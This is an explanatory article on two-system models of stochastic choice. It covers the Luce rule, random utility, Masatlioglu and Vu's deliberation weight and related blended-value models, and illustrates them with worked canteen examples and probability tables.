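# Two-System Models of Stochastic Choice: The Deliberation Weight and What It Says about Rationality

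## Choices that vary and two kinds of thinking

People who face the same options twice often choose differently. Economists and psychologists call this stochastic choice ("stochastic" means governed by chance) and have built many models of it. Two-system models start from the psychological idea that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. In these models, intuition settles some choices and deliberation settles the rest. The deliberation weight is the share that deliberation settles. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, give a recent version and propose the weight as a measure of how rational a person's choices are.

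### How much choices vary

Experimenters have been finding this variation for more than 70 years, mostly in choices between gambles. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, recruited 166 people at the University of Warwick and showed each of them 50 pairs of gambles four times. Each gamble had three possible outcomes between a loss of £1 and a win of £5. People saw no results between choices, so they had no wins or losses to react to. At the end, a computer picked one of their choices and played it for real money, which gave them a reason to choose the gamble they preferred every time. In three of the pairs, one gamble was plainly better than the other. The researchers used these pairs to check attention, then removed them along with the eleven people who failed the check.

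That left 155 people and 47 pairs. Each person saw each pair four times, which allows six comparisons between answers. The answers matched in 80.7% of these comparisons. Coin tosses would have matched half the time, so these people were far from guessing, but a firm preference in every pair would have produced 100% agreement.

Spicer and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the questions explained the changes, although a gamble can look generous after a run of poor ones. Answers agreed no more often when a block of questions was repeated in the same order than in a different one. In a second experiment, 28 people answered 72 other pairs twelve times each over three days. Their answers agreed 76.0% of the time, again with no effect of order. Answers agreed less the further apart the repeats were, but Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, describes the share of reversals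 as substantial whether days or minutes separate the trials.

People in the Warwick experiments became more consistent as they went on, but their choices did not improve. In the first experiment, they increasingly chose the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome over the one with the higher average payout. This is a problem for judging rationality by consistency alone.

Some of the variation may be intentional. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten choices between lotteries. When they repeated questions far apart and without warning, 90% of the students changed at least one answer. They then asked seven of the questions three times in a row, after telling the students they would do so, and 71% still changed an answer. Nearly all the variation was on the four questions with no obvious winner, such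 as a choice between a lottery paying 38 tokens three times in four and 77 otherwise, and one with an even chance of paying 16 or 94. Across the distant repeats, between 39% and 51% of students varied their answers to each of these four questions, compared with at most 6% for each of the other six. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of the students who had varied their answers in the back-to-back round said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge. These are self-reports, but they fit the behaviour, since someone who merely slips has little reason to answer the same question differently seconds later.

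Theorists disagree about why a person's choices vary. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2012) sorts the explanations by the source of the variation. In the first, tastes themselves fluctuate. In the second, a person has one stable ranking of the options but sometimes fails to pick the best. In the third, which the paper's own model adopts, people mix their answers because they prefer a mixture to either option alone. Two-system models are closest to the second explanation, and they add a psychological account of the failures.

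### Rules for choices that vary

A menu is the set of options on offer in one choice. A random choice function gives the probability ρ(x, S) of choosing each option x from each menu S. The probabilities on any one menu add up to 1, and an option that is not on the menu has probability 0. If a canteen serves soup and pasta, and a regular takes the soup on 12 days out of 20, the estimate of ρ(soup, {soup, pasta}) is 0.6. A crowd can produce the same 0.6 without any customer's choices varying, if 60% of customers always take soup and the others never do. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues distinguish these two cases. The idea of two processes in one head applies to the regular, whose own choices vary, although economists often have data only on crowds.

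Traditional economics does not allow for variation of the first sort. A rational chooser has one fixed ranking of all the options and always takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Someone who ranks salad first, soup second and pasta third takes salad with probability 1 whenever the canteen has it, and takes pasta only when there is nothing else. A person who likes two dishes equally might take either, but exact ties should be rare, and Agranov and Ortoleva found far too much variation for ties to explain.

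The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule in 1959 that builds the variation in. Under the Luce rule each option has a fixed positive number attached to it, its Luce weight w, and a person chooses each option in proportion to that number:

ρ(x, S) = w(x) / (the sum of w over all the options in S)

Let the weights be 5 for soup, 3 for pasta and 2 for salad. With all three on the menu the total is 10, so the probability of soup is 5/10. If the salad runs out, the total drops to 8 and the probability of soup rises to 5/8. Probabilities for the other menus are calculated the same way.

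| Menu | Soup | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, salad | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Soup, pasta | 62.5% | 37.5% | – |
| Soup, salad | 71.4% | – | 28.6% |
| Pasta, salad | – | 60% | 40% |

The odds of soup against pasta are 5 to 3 whether or not the menu includes the salad. This is an example of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the relative odds of two options do not change when a third is added or removed. The Luce rule always satisfies IIA because adding an option changes only the total, which is the denominator of both probabilities.

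IIA is a strong assumption, and the best-known objection to it goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. A traveller goes to work by car half the time and by red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for the paint. If the traveller finds the two buses equally attractive, all three options have the same Luce weight, so the car's share of trips falls from a half to a third. It is far more plausible that the car keeps about half and the buses split the rest, which changes the odds of car against red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

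The traveller who behaves in that plausible way still satisfies a weaker condition called regularity: adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one already there. The car stays at 50% and the red bus falls to 25%. In the canteen, adding salad lowers soup from 62.5% to 50% and pasta from 37.5% to 30%. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that real choices often violate regularity, and in their own model they must, unless the person's choices never vary. Someone may mix two gambles because each covers the other's bad outcome. Removing one gamble from the menu makes the other less appealing, so the probability of choosing the remaining gamble can fall.

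Another condition, weak stochastic transitivity, holds if a person who chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time also chooses x over z at least half the time. The canteen numbers satisfy it, with soup chosen over pasta 62.5% of the time, pasta over salad 60%, and soup over salad 71.4%. Every Luce rule satisfies it, because a person chooses one option over another at least half the time exactly when the first option's weight is at least as large as the second's.

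The random utility model is the formal version of fluctuating tastes. In it the chooser always takes the best option, but by a ranking that varies at random from one occasion to the next. The canteen table fits this description too. Let the regular wake up with one of these rankings in mind:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, salad | 30% |
| Soup, salad, pasta | 20% |
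| Pasta, soup, salad | 21.4% |
| Pasta, salad, soup | 8.6% |
| Salad, soup, pasta | 12.5% |
| Salad, pasta, soup | 7.5% |

Soup comes first on 50% of mornings and ahead of pasta on 62.5% (30 + 20 + 12.5), as the Luce rule requires, and the remaining entries also match. The Luce rule is therefore a special case of the random utility model. The same rule results from giving each option a fixed value, the logarithm of its Luce weight, and adding independent random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Applied economists call this the logit model.

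Random utility models in general are much less restrictive than the Luce rule. They can handle the buses if the traveller ranks the car above both on half of all mornings and below both on the other half, with the two orders of the buses equally likely. They can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose the rankings soup–pasta–salad, pasta–salad–soup and salad–soup–pasta each occur a third of the time. Soup then beats pasta two times in three and pasta beats salad two times in three, but soup beats salad only once in three. No random utility model can violate regularity, however, because a dish that ranks first among three also ranks first in any pair that includes it.

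### Intuition and deliberation

The fixed ranking allows no variation in choice and the Luce rule has variation in every choice, but psychology gives a reason to think that something like each could operate in the same person.

The modern distinction came out of research on reasoning puzzles. In one, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and say which ones they need to turn over to check that every vowel has an even number behind it. The answer is E and 7, but most people get it wrong, often by choosing E and 4. In 1974 Wason and Jonathan Evans suggested that one kind of process produces the choice and another produces the reasons people give for it. *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, a retrospective on Wason's work, traces the first dual-process theory to this puzzle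 and an earlier one of his.

In 1996, Steven Sloman distinguished associative thinking, which relies on similarity and past experience, from rule-based thinking. Keith Stanovich used the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized them in 2011. System 1, the intuitive process, is fast and automatic. System 2, the deliberate process, is slow and takes effort. Evans and Stanovich (2013) define the difference more narrowly. In their account, deliberate processing supports hypothetical thinking and makes heavy demands on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. They were responding to critics who doubt the distinction, and they accept that some of the objections apply to some of the theories.

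Psychologists who accept the distinction still disagree about how the two processes interact. In the parallel-competitive account, which Sloman favoured, both run at once and each produces an answer. The canteen regular feels drawn to the soup while judging that the salad would be better, and lunch depends on which process wins. In the default-interventionist account, held by Kahneman and by Evans and Stanovich, intuition proposes an answer first. Deliberation monitors it, usually with little effort, and may endorse or override it. The regular is already reaching for the soup, and takes the salad only if deliberation overrides that first response. The accounts differ over what happens just before a choice, which matters for response times, but in both, intuition determines the choice on some days and deliberation on others.

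A theory of choice based on these two processes needs a rule for each. Masatlioglu and Vu give System 2 the fixed ranking, because careful comparison of everything on the menu should lead to the best option. They give System 1 the Luce rule. Quick judgements are noisy and can depend on how familiar or eye-catching an option is as much as on how good it is, so the Luce weights need not follow the person's considered ranking. The two can still agree, since Masatlioglu and Vu follow Kahneman in allowing that intuition can be accurate on average.

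Deliberation and intuition do conflict in the canteen. The regular ranks salad first on reflection, but the regular's intuition follows the weights of 5, 3 and 2. The regular would eat salad every day if deliberation always decided, and one day in five if intuition always did. What are the probabilities of salad, soup and pasta if each process decides some of the time?

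## The general form: one weight, two choice rules

Suppose the regular chooses lunch by deliberation on two days out of five and by intuition on the other three. The probability of salad is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The regular eats soup and pasta only when choosing by intuition, so their probabilities are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, respectively.

### The mixture formula

This calculation averages two sets of probabilities, one for each process. For any option x on any menu S, the general form is

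ρ(x, S) = (1 − α) ρ₁(x, S) + α ρ₂(x, S)

Here ρ₁ is the random choice function of the intuitive process, ρ₂ is that of the deliberate process, and α is the deliberation weight, which is 0.4 in the canteen example. Both ρ₁ and ρ₂ can be any rule that gives a probability for every option on every menu. A fixed ranking is one such rule, because it gives the highest-ranked option on the menu probability 1 and every other option probability 0.

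The formula assumes that a single process makes each choice, with no compromise between the two. It also assumes that α is the same for every menu, so the regular deliberates on 40% of days whether the canteen has two dishes or three. It does not specify how the processes interact. Masatlioglu and Vu define α as the probability that System 2 controls the final decision, which fits both psychological accounts. The two processes may compete, with deliberation prevailing 40% of the time, or deliberation may override an intuitive first response 40% of the time.

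The formula alone does not rule out any choice frequencies, because it holds for every α from 0 to 1 if ρ₁ and ρ₂ both equal those frequencies. It also does not identify which process is the deliberate one, since swapping ρ₁ and ρ₂ and replacing α with 1 − α leaves every probability unchanged. The content of a two-system model therefore comes entirely from the restrictions the modeller places on ρ₁ and ρ₂.

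Masatlioglu and Vu's dual-system thinking model, or DST model, has the Luce rule in the first slot and the fixed ranking in the second, so the probability of an option is

ρ(x, S) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (the sum of w over S) + α if x is the best option in S

and the last α drops out for every option that is not the best. They require α to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that both processes have some influence. With α at 0.4, the regular's choices look like this:

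| Menu | Soup | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, salad | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Soup, pasta | 77.5% | 22.5% | – |
| Soup, salad | 42.9% | – | 57.1% |
| Pasta, salad | – | 36% | 64% |

Deliberation adds 40 percentage points to the choice probability of the highest-ranked dish on the menu. When the salad runs out, soup becomes the highest-ranked dish, and its probability rises from 30% to 77.5%. Under the Luce rule alone, it would rise only from 50% to 62.5%.

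The regular picks the best dish more often than the regular deliberates, because intuition sometimes leads to it too. On the full menu, intuition accounts for 12 of salad's 52 percentage points. But if α fell below about 0.23, the regular would eat soup more often than salad on the full menu, despite ranking salad first. Without pasta on the menu, this would happen below 0.30. How often someone chooses an option is thus a poor guide to how highly they rank it, unless the deliberation weight is large or the two processes agree.

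The DST model is also a random utility model. The six morning rankings reproduce the canteen's Luce probabilities. If we multiply the probability of each ranking by 0.6, then add 0.4 to that of salad–soup–pasta, which rises from 12.5% to 47.5%, we get exactly the table above. The model therefore obeys regularity, and choices alone cannot distinguish a person with two systems from a person with one system and fluctuating tastes, if one of those tastes is unusually common.

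### What can fill the two slots

Several older models have the same form. The table gives each model's choice probabilities for the full canteen menu. The deliberate ranking is always salad, then soup, then pasta, and α is 0.4 except in the two single-process models.

| Model | Intuitive rule | Deliberate rule | Soup | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce rule (α = 0) | Luce weights 5, 3, 2 | none | 50% | 30% | 20% |
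| Tremble | every dish equally likely | fixed ranking | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| DST | Luce weights 5, 3, 2 | fixed ranking | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Dual random utility | fixed ranking: soup, pasta, salad | fixed ranking | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Utility maximisation (α = 1) | none | fixed ranking | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The DST model approaches the Luce rule as α approaches 0 and the traditional rational chooser as α approaches 1. If all the Luce weights are equal, it becomes the tremble model, in which the chooser knows the best option but, with probability 1 − α, picks at random from the whole menu. With α at 0.4, this chooser takes the best of two options 70% of the time, the best of three 60% of the time and the best of ten 46% of the time.

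The tremble model assumes that a person who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. This is hard to believe when one wrong option is nearly as good as the best and another is awful, or when one is in plain sight and another is at the bottom of a list. Unequal Luce weights remove this restriction but add a number to estimate for each option.

Both choice rules can also be fixed rankings. In *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*, Manzini and Mariotti (2016) study a chooser with two rankings who uses one with probability α and the other with probability 1 − α, and always takes the top option on the ranking in use. Neither ranking has to be the deliberate one. A shopper might rank products differently when in a hurry, while the shop's records show only what was bought. A couple might share one account, so that the data don't show who did the shopping. The formula also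 describes a population made up of two types of people.

Manzini and Mariotti found conditions on the choices themselves that detect this kind of behaviour. Suppose a colleague of the regular's ranks soup, pasta, salad by intuition and salad, pasta, soup by deliberation, again with α at 0.4. Pasta comes second on both lists. The colleague takes pasta over soup 40% of the time and over salad 60% of the time.

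Under one condition, Constant Expansion, an option that has the same probability on two menus keeps that probability when the menus are combined. Suppose the colleague chooses salad 40% of the time against soup and 40% of the time against pasta. Since 40% is the share of deliberate days, salad must be the deliberate choice on both menus. It is then also the deliberate choice when all three dishes are available, so its probability stays at 40%.

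Under Negative Expansion, if an option's probabilities on two menus differ and are both below 1, the option is never chosen from the merged menu. The colleague chose pasta over soup 40% of the time, through deliberation, and pasta over salad 60% of the time, through intuition. Deliberation therefore ranks salad above pasta and intuition ranks soup above pasta, so the colleague never chooses pasta when all three dishes are on offer.

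Provided α is not one half, a random choice function satisfies regularity and these two conditions if and only if it comes from two fixed rankings. The conditions do not specify a number of rankings or options, but they imply that at most two options on any menu have a positive probability, and that the only possible probabilities are 0, α, 1 − α and 1.

The exception at one half arises because a choice probability of 50% could then come from either ranking. If the colleague deliberated on exactly half of all days, pasta would be chosen 50% of the time against soup and 50% of the time against salad, but never from the menu with all three, so Constant Expansion would fail. To cover this case, Manzini and Mariotti replace Constant Expansion with Contraction Consistency, which requires that if adding an option lowers x's probability on one menu, adding it also lowers x's probability on every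 subset of that menu that contains x.

No real data will be this tidy, and Manzini and Mariotti describe the dual random utility model as an idealisation of behaviour that clusters around two options. The DST model can come as close to it as one likes. If soup, pasta and salad have Luce weights of 10,000, 100 and 1, intuition picks soup about 99% of the time from the full menu and the higher-weighted dish about 99% of the time from any pair. With α at 0.4 and the regular's own deliberate ranking, the probabilities are 59.4% for soup, 0.6% for pasta and 40.0% for salad, almost the same as in the dual random utility row of the table. The main difference is that every option always has a positive probability in the DST model.

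Manzini and Mariotti also let the probability of each ranking depend on the menu, for several reasons. The impulsive self may choose more often when the menu has more temptations, and time pressure may matter less when there is little to compare. A diner who sees frog legs on a restaurant's menu may take them as a sign of a skilled kitchen and become more willing to order the steak.

This change lets the model explain choices that break regularity. The best-known case is the attraction effect, in which people choose a target option more often when the options include a decoy that is clearly worse than the target but hard to compare with the target's rival. Suppose one ranking is target, rival, decoy and the other is rival, target, decoy. If the chance of using the first ranking is 50% without the decoy and 65% with it, the target's share rises from 50% to 65%, although nobody picks the decoy.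 The model explains the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle one in a range, in the same way.

The model no longer predicts the size of any probability, but it still restricts which options can be chosen. A person has a positive probability of choosing at most two options from any menu. If they sometimes choose an option from a menu, they choose it at least sometimes from any subset of that menu that includes it, and if they always choose it from the larger menu, they always choose it from the subset. These restrictions do not explain why a decoy should shift the probabilities. Manzini and Mariotti themselves describe menu dependence as a "catch-all concept" for whatever psychological or other factors are at work, so the explanation has to come from a theory of the weight.

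### Other stories behind the same numbers

The DST formula also fits the choices of people who do not have two systems. Masatlioglu and Vu describe three such cases, and α has a different meaning in each.

The first is imperfect memory. Someone who has tried all the options before recalls the relevant experience with probability α and chooses the best option, and otherwise chooses by the Luce rule. Here α measures how reliable the person's memory is, so a regular customer who remembers every lunch perfectly would have a weight of 1 without thinking hard about any of them.

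The formula also describes a person who sometimes follows a recommendation. Suppose the canteen displays a dietitian's list with salad at the top, and the regular follows it on 40% of days. The probabilities are the same as before, but the ranking is now the dietitian's and α measures the regular's trust in it. A regular who thought more carefully about lunch might follow the list less often.

In the remaining case the person has two selves, one that always picks its favourite and one that prefers a mixture of options and chooses by the Luce rule. The person's choices then vary because they like variety or want to hedge. Most of the Los Angeles students who changed their answers to back-to-back questions gave reasons like these. If those reasons were accurate, the random part of their choices was as intentional as the rest, and it would be wrong to call it intuitive.

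All of these people produce the same choice probabilities, so a good fit shows only that the formula describes the choices. Showing that a fast process and a slow one produced them requires a different kind of evidence.

### Weighing values before the choice

In a mixture model, the weight is the probability that one process, rather than the other, makes the choice on a given day. In another family of models, the weight applies to the options' values. Each system scores every option, and the person makes a single choice based on the weighted average of the scores.

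Schneider (2018), in *A Dual System Model of Risk and Time Preferences*, builds a model of this kind that he calls Dual Process Utility. It extends a dual system model of choice under risk that Mukherjee published in 2010, so that it also covers choices between earlier and later rewards. The value of a plan is

V = (1 − θ) V₁ + θ V₂

where V₁ is System 1's valuation and V₂ is System 2's. Schneider calls θ a person's cognitive type, the degree to which they rely on calculation over feeling. System 1 discounts the future more heavily and may distort probabilities. System 2 behaves like the rational agent of textbooks, and when Schneider applies the model he assumes that it simply adds up the expected money, with no discount for delay.

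Averaging values can produce behaviour that neither system would show alone. In an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, which Schneider uses as an example, most people preferred 100 Dutch guilders immediately to 110 guilders in four weeks. When both dates were 26 weeks later, most preferred the 110 guilders. Suppose that System 1 values money in proportion to its amount but takes off 20% for every four weeks of delay, and that θ is one half.

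| Offer | System 1's value | System 2's value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 in 4 weeks | 88 | 110 | 99 |
| 100 in 26 weeks | 23.4 | 100 | 61.7 |
| 110 in 30 weeks | 20.6 | 110 | 65.3 |

System 1 prefers the 100 guilders in both pairs and System 2 prefers the 110 in both, but their average switches from the 100 to the 110 when both dates are half a year away. System 1 distinguishes sharply between now and four weeks' time but barely between the two distant dates, so System 2's preference prevails in the distant choice. Schneider proves that this reversal, known as present bias, occurs in his model exactly when θ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

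If each system always chose its preferred option, the mixture would not produce the reversal. The person would choose the 110 guilders with probability α in both pairs, and a shift towards patience would require a change in α or randomness within one of the systems.

The two kinds of weight also measure different things. Someone with θ at 0.5 always takes the 100 guilders now, and someone with θ at 0.6 always waits for the 110, because the tipping point is about 0.55 and Schneider's model has no randomness. A mixture weight of 0.5 or 0.6 would mean waiting on half or three fifths of occasions. Unlike a mixture weight, which is a probability, θ depends on the units of the two valuations. Doubling all of System 1's values would leave its preferences unchanged but move the tipping point to about 0.71.

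Schneider bases his reason for adding the systems up in this way on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining many people's preferences into one. If each system has consistent preferences of the standard kind, the person as a whole maximises expected utility, and the person goes along with the systems whenever they agree, then the person's values must be a weighted sum of the systems' values. The argument covers two systems that differ only in their patience and their attitude to risk. It does not cover the version in which System 1 distorts probabilities, and Schneider notes that other theorists have found obstacles to extending it.

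Neuroscientists use the same type of weight. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes planning from habit. A model-based learner plans with a mental map of how actions lead to outcomes, while a model-free learner repeats actions that were rewarded. Planning and habit correspond only loosely to deliberation and intuition, but the study's design is a clear example of how to separate two contributions to choice.

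Seventeen people chose between two symbols on each of 201 trials. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen otherwise. On the second screen, they chose between two more options, each with a slowly drifting chance of winning money. Habit and planning favor different choices after a symbol leads to its less likely screen and the person wins there. Someone choosing by habit would tend to repeat the symbol because it led to a win, while someone planning ahead would tend to switch because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the screen that paid.

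People showed signs of both. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of the effect depended on whether the route had been the usual one. Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid model in which the value of each symbol is a weighted average. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives the formula for this hybrid:

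Q(net) = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

This w is a deliberation weight on values and is unrelated to the Luce weight. Its median across the 17 people was 0.39, and the middle half fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The model turns the net values into choice probabilities with the softmax rule, which gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its value). With a larger β, people choose the higher-valued option more consistently, and with β = 0 they choose at random.

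Some models, such as the one in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, instead use a separate multiplier for each kind of value. For the two values alone, the two forms are equivalent, because multiplying out β × Q(net) gives a multiplier of βw for planning and β(1 − w) for habit. Separate multipliers make it easier to see that a low w can come from weak planning or from strong habit, and that w alone is not enough to tell which.

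Daw and colleagues found that the hybrid fitted better than planning alone or habit alone, but they did not fit a model in which one system or the other takes over on each trial. The weight of 0.39 therefore does not show whether people average the values or alternate between planning and habit. The study's brain scans give better evidence. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to habit learning, reflected both kinds of value, and it reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. This suggests that the two valuations combine before the choice. However, this is a correlation among 17 people, and Daw and colleagues note that the signal could mix several sources.

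### Deliberation as a multiplier that grows with time

A deliberation weight can also act on a single set of values, by setting how strongly they influence the choice. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, study a person who has a limited time to decide. In their model the probability of an option x is proportional to

exp(λu(x) + b(x))

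where u(x) is the option's true value to the person, b(x) is an initial bias towards it, and the multiplier λ grows with the time available. (The paper itself divides u by a noise term, so λ here is the inverse of the λ printed there.) With no time at all, λ is 0 and the bias alone decides. With unlimited time, λ grows without limit and the person always picks the best option.

Their illustration uses four QR codes. You pick one and receive a euro for every black square in it. The codes have 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares, but you aren't told these totals. With no time to look, you pick whichever code catches your eye. With unlimited time, you count the squares and take the code with 248. With a few seconds, you might check a small sample of squares in each code and pick the code whose sample has the most black ones, which makes you more likely to confuse two codes with similar totals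 than two with very different ones. Even ten minutes may not be enough to count accurately, since three research assistants given that long came back with three different sets of totals.

Unlike the DST model, this model has no second process. People have one set of values that they do not yet know well, and they gradually discover them by thinking. If the bias b(x) is the logarithm of the Luce weight w(x), this model has the same two extremes as the DST model: the Luce rule with no deliberation time and utility maximisation with unlimited time.

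The two choice rules differ at intermediate values of the deliberation weight. Suppose salad has a value of 2, soup 1 and pasta 0, and the biases are the logarithms of the usual Luce weights.

| Multiplier λ | Soup | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 41.7% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 21.4% | 1.4% | 77.1% |

As the regular takes longer to think, the chance of choosing pasta falls much faster than the chance of choosing soup, because pasta is further below salad in value. Moving λ from 0 to 1.1 triples the odds of salad against soup and multiplies the odds of salad against pasta by nine. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat this change in the odds as a measure of how much evidence the person has processed, and it shows both which option the person prefers and how strongly.

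In the DST model, extra deliberation reduces the shares of soup and pasta by the same proportion. For salad to make up 50% of lunches, the deliberation weight must be 0.375, which leaves soup with 31.25% and pasta with 18.75%, still in the ratio of 5 to 3. A deliberate DST chooser always picks the best option, so while that option is on the menu, deliberation never favors the second-best over the worst.

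### What happens when an option disappears

The difference between averaging values and mixing choices leaves a trace in choices from different menus. Take any model that averages two valuations, with a fixed weight θ and with values that do not depend on the rest of the menu. Each option then has one blended value V(x) = (1 − θ)V₁(x) + θV₂(x). If the person chooses by softmax, the odds of x against y are

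exp(βV(x)) / exp(βV(y)) = exp(β[V(x) − V(y)])

No third option appears in this expression, so the model obeys IIA. It is a Luce rule in which option x has weight exp(βV(x)). The model with deliberation time is also a Luce rule as long as the time stays fixed, with weight exp(λu(x) + b(x)). Conversely, by Luce's theorem, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues restate, any choices with positive probabilities that obey IIA on every menu come from some softmax rule.

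A person who blends two valuations with a fixed weight chooses from menus exactly as a person with one valuation and some noise would, however elaborate the two valuations are. Evidence for blended models therefore has to come from something other than the menu, such as a history of wins, a delay or a deadline.

Mixing probabilities breaks IIA. On the full menu, the regular eats soup and pasta only on intuitive days, so their odds are the ratio of their Luce weights, 5 to 3. Without the salad, soup is the best dish, so the regular also chooses it on every deliberate day, and the odds rise to 77.5 to 22.5, or about 3.4 to 1. Masatlioglu and Vu show that, for any three options, the odds of the second-best against the worst are higher when the best is absent.

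Someone who chooses by softmax over blended values can have the same choice probabilities on the full menu as the regular (soup 30%, pasta 18% and salad 52%). Such a match is always possible, because the blended values can be the logarithms of those probabilities. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them choose from the full menu. IIA then determines the softmax chooser's probabilities on every smaller menu, and the table shows how often each of them chooses the dish that the regular ranks higher.

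| Menu | Dish | Mixture, α = 0.4 | Softmax over blended values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, salad | Salad | 52% | 52% |
| Soup, pasta | Soup | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| Soup, salad | Salad | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| Pasta, salad | Salad | 64% | 74.3% |

The two choosers differ most clearly when the salad runs out. Over 100 lunches from the soup-and-pasta menu, the regular would choose soup about 77 or 78 times and the softmax chooser about 62 or 63 times, a gap of 15 percentage points. A researcher could detect this gap with a modest amount of data, though a smaller deliberation weight would shrink it.

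Testing for IIA can rule out the DST model but cannot confirm it. If choices among three or more options obey IIA, the DST model is wrong even if α varies from menu to menu, because Masatlioglu and Vu's argument about the second-best option holds for any weights that give both processes some influence on each menu. If choices violate IIA, fixed-weight blending is wrong, but blending with a weight that changes with the menu is still possible, since the blended values would change too. Explanations without a second system, such as the similarity between a red bus and a blue one, also remain possible. Daw and colleagues' experiment could not test for IIA because participants never faced more than two options at a time.

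## What sets the weight

The models described so far take the deliberation weight as given. The regular deliberates on 40% of days, but the models don't explain why it is 40% and not 10%, or why it is the same for two dishes as for three. Masatlioglu and Vu derive the weight from a compromise between the two systems. Other theorists make it depend on the circumstances of the choice, such as a smell that sets off a craving or a supermarket shelf that looks different from last week's.

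### A compromise between the systems

The derivation combines the default-interventionist account with the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who spend as little mental effort as they can get away with. Deliberation therefore intervenes only when intuition's answer isn't good enough. Masatlioglu and Vu read the Luce weight w(x) as the ease of choosing x, and they treat 1/w(x) as the cost of choosing it. System 1 sets the probabilities on a menu so as to minimise

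the sum of ρ(x)² / w(x)

Because the probability is squared, each extra percentage point on a dish adds more cost than the last, so System 1 minimizes its cost by spreading its choices. If the cost were just ρ(x)/w(x), it would pick the easiest dish every time. With the canteen weights of 5, 3 and 2, soup every day has a cost of 0.2, while 50% soup, 30% pasta and 20% salad has a cost of 0.1, the minimum. Raising the probability of a dish adds cost at the rate 2ρ(x)/w(x), and the total is smallest when this rate is equal for all dishes. The probabilities are then proportional to the weights, so System 1 on its own follows the Luce rule.

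System 2 cares only about how often the person chooses the best option. It requires that probability to exceed System 1's by at least m:

ρ(best, S) ≥ w(best)/w(S) + m

where w(S) is the sum of the weights on the menu. Moving away from the Luce rule is costly, so the best option gains exactly m and no more. The other options lose m between them, and they still divide what is left in proportion to their weights. Together they started with 1 − w(best)/w(S), so each of them shrinks by the same fraction. In the DST model, that fraction is the deliberation weight:

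α = m / (1 − w(best)/w(S))

Suppose a sandwich counter sells egg, ham and cheese with Luce weights of 1, 1 and 2, and egg is the best. A customer relying on intuition alone would choose egg 25% of the time, ham 25% and cheese 50%. If m is 0.30, the probability of choosing egg rises to 55%, leaving 15% for ham and 30% for cheese. The formula gives α = 0.30/0.75 = 0.40, and putting 0.40 into the mixture formula gives the same three probabilities.

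α is the fraction of intuition's mistakes that deliberation corrects. Its denominator is System 1's error rate, the probability that intuition alone misses the best option. Its numerator is the share of occasions on which deliberation turns a wrong choice into the right one. In the example, the person deliberates on 40% of occasions. Deliberation changes the sandwich on 30% of occasions and confirms the egg sandwich on the other 10%.

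This explains the form of the model better than it explains the weight. The derivation replaces one free number, α, with another, m, and leaves the source of m unexplained. It also assumes that System 2 knows the best option on every menu without effort, although the cognitive-miser idea depends on thinking taking effort. And it is odd for an automatic process to solve a minimisation problem. Masatlioglu and Vu describe a person who intentionally sets the probability of choosing each option, which sounds more like deliberation than intuition.

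### Why the weight might differ between menus

The derivation treats each menu separately. Masatlioglu and Vu show that α is the same on every menu if and only if m is proportional to System 1's error rate. The table shows α for the canteen under this requirement and under two others that System 2 might plausibly impose: the same m of 0.30 on every menu, or a probability of at least 52% for the best dish.

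| Menu | Intuition's error rate | m needed for α = 0.40 | α if m is always 0.30 | α if the best dish must reach 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, salad | 80% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Soup, pasta | 37.5% | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Soup, salad | 71.4% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Pasta, salad | 60% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With a fixed m, the regular deliberates most on the soup-and-pasta menu, where intuition makes the fewest mistakes. If the target is fixed instead, the regular doesn't deliberate on that menu at all, because intuition already chooses soup 62.5% of the time.

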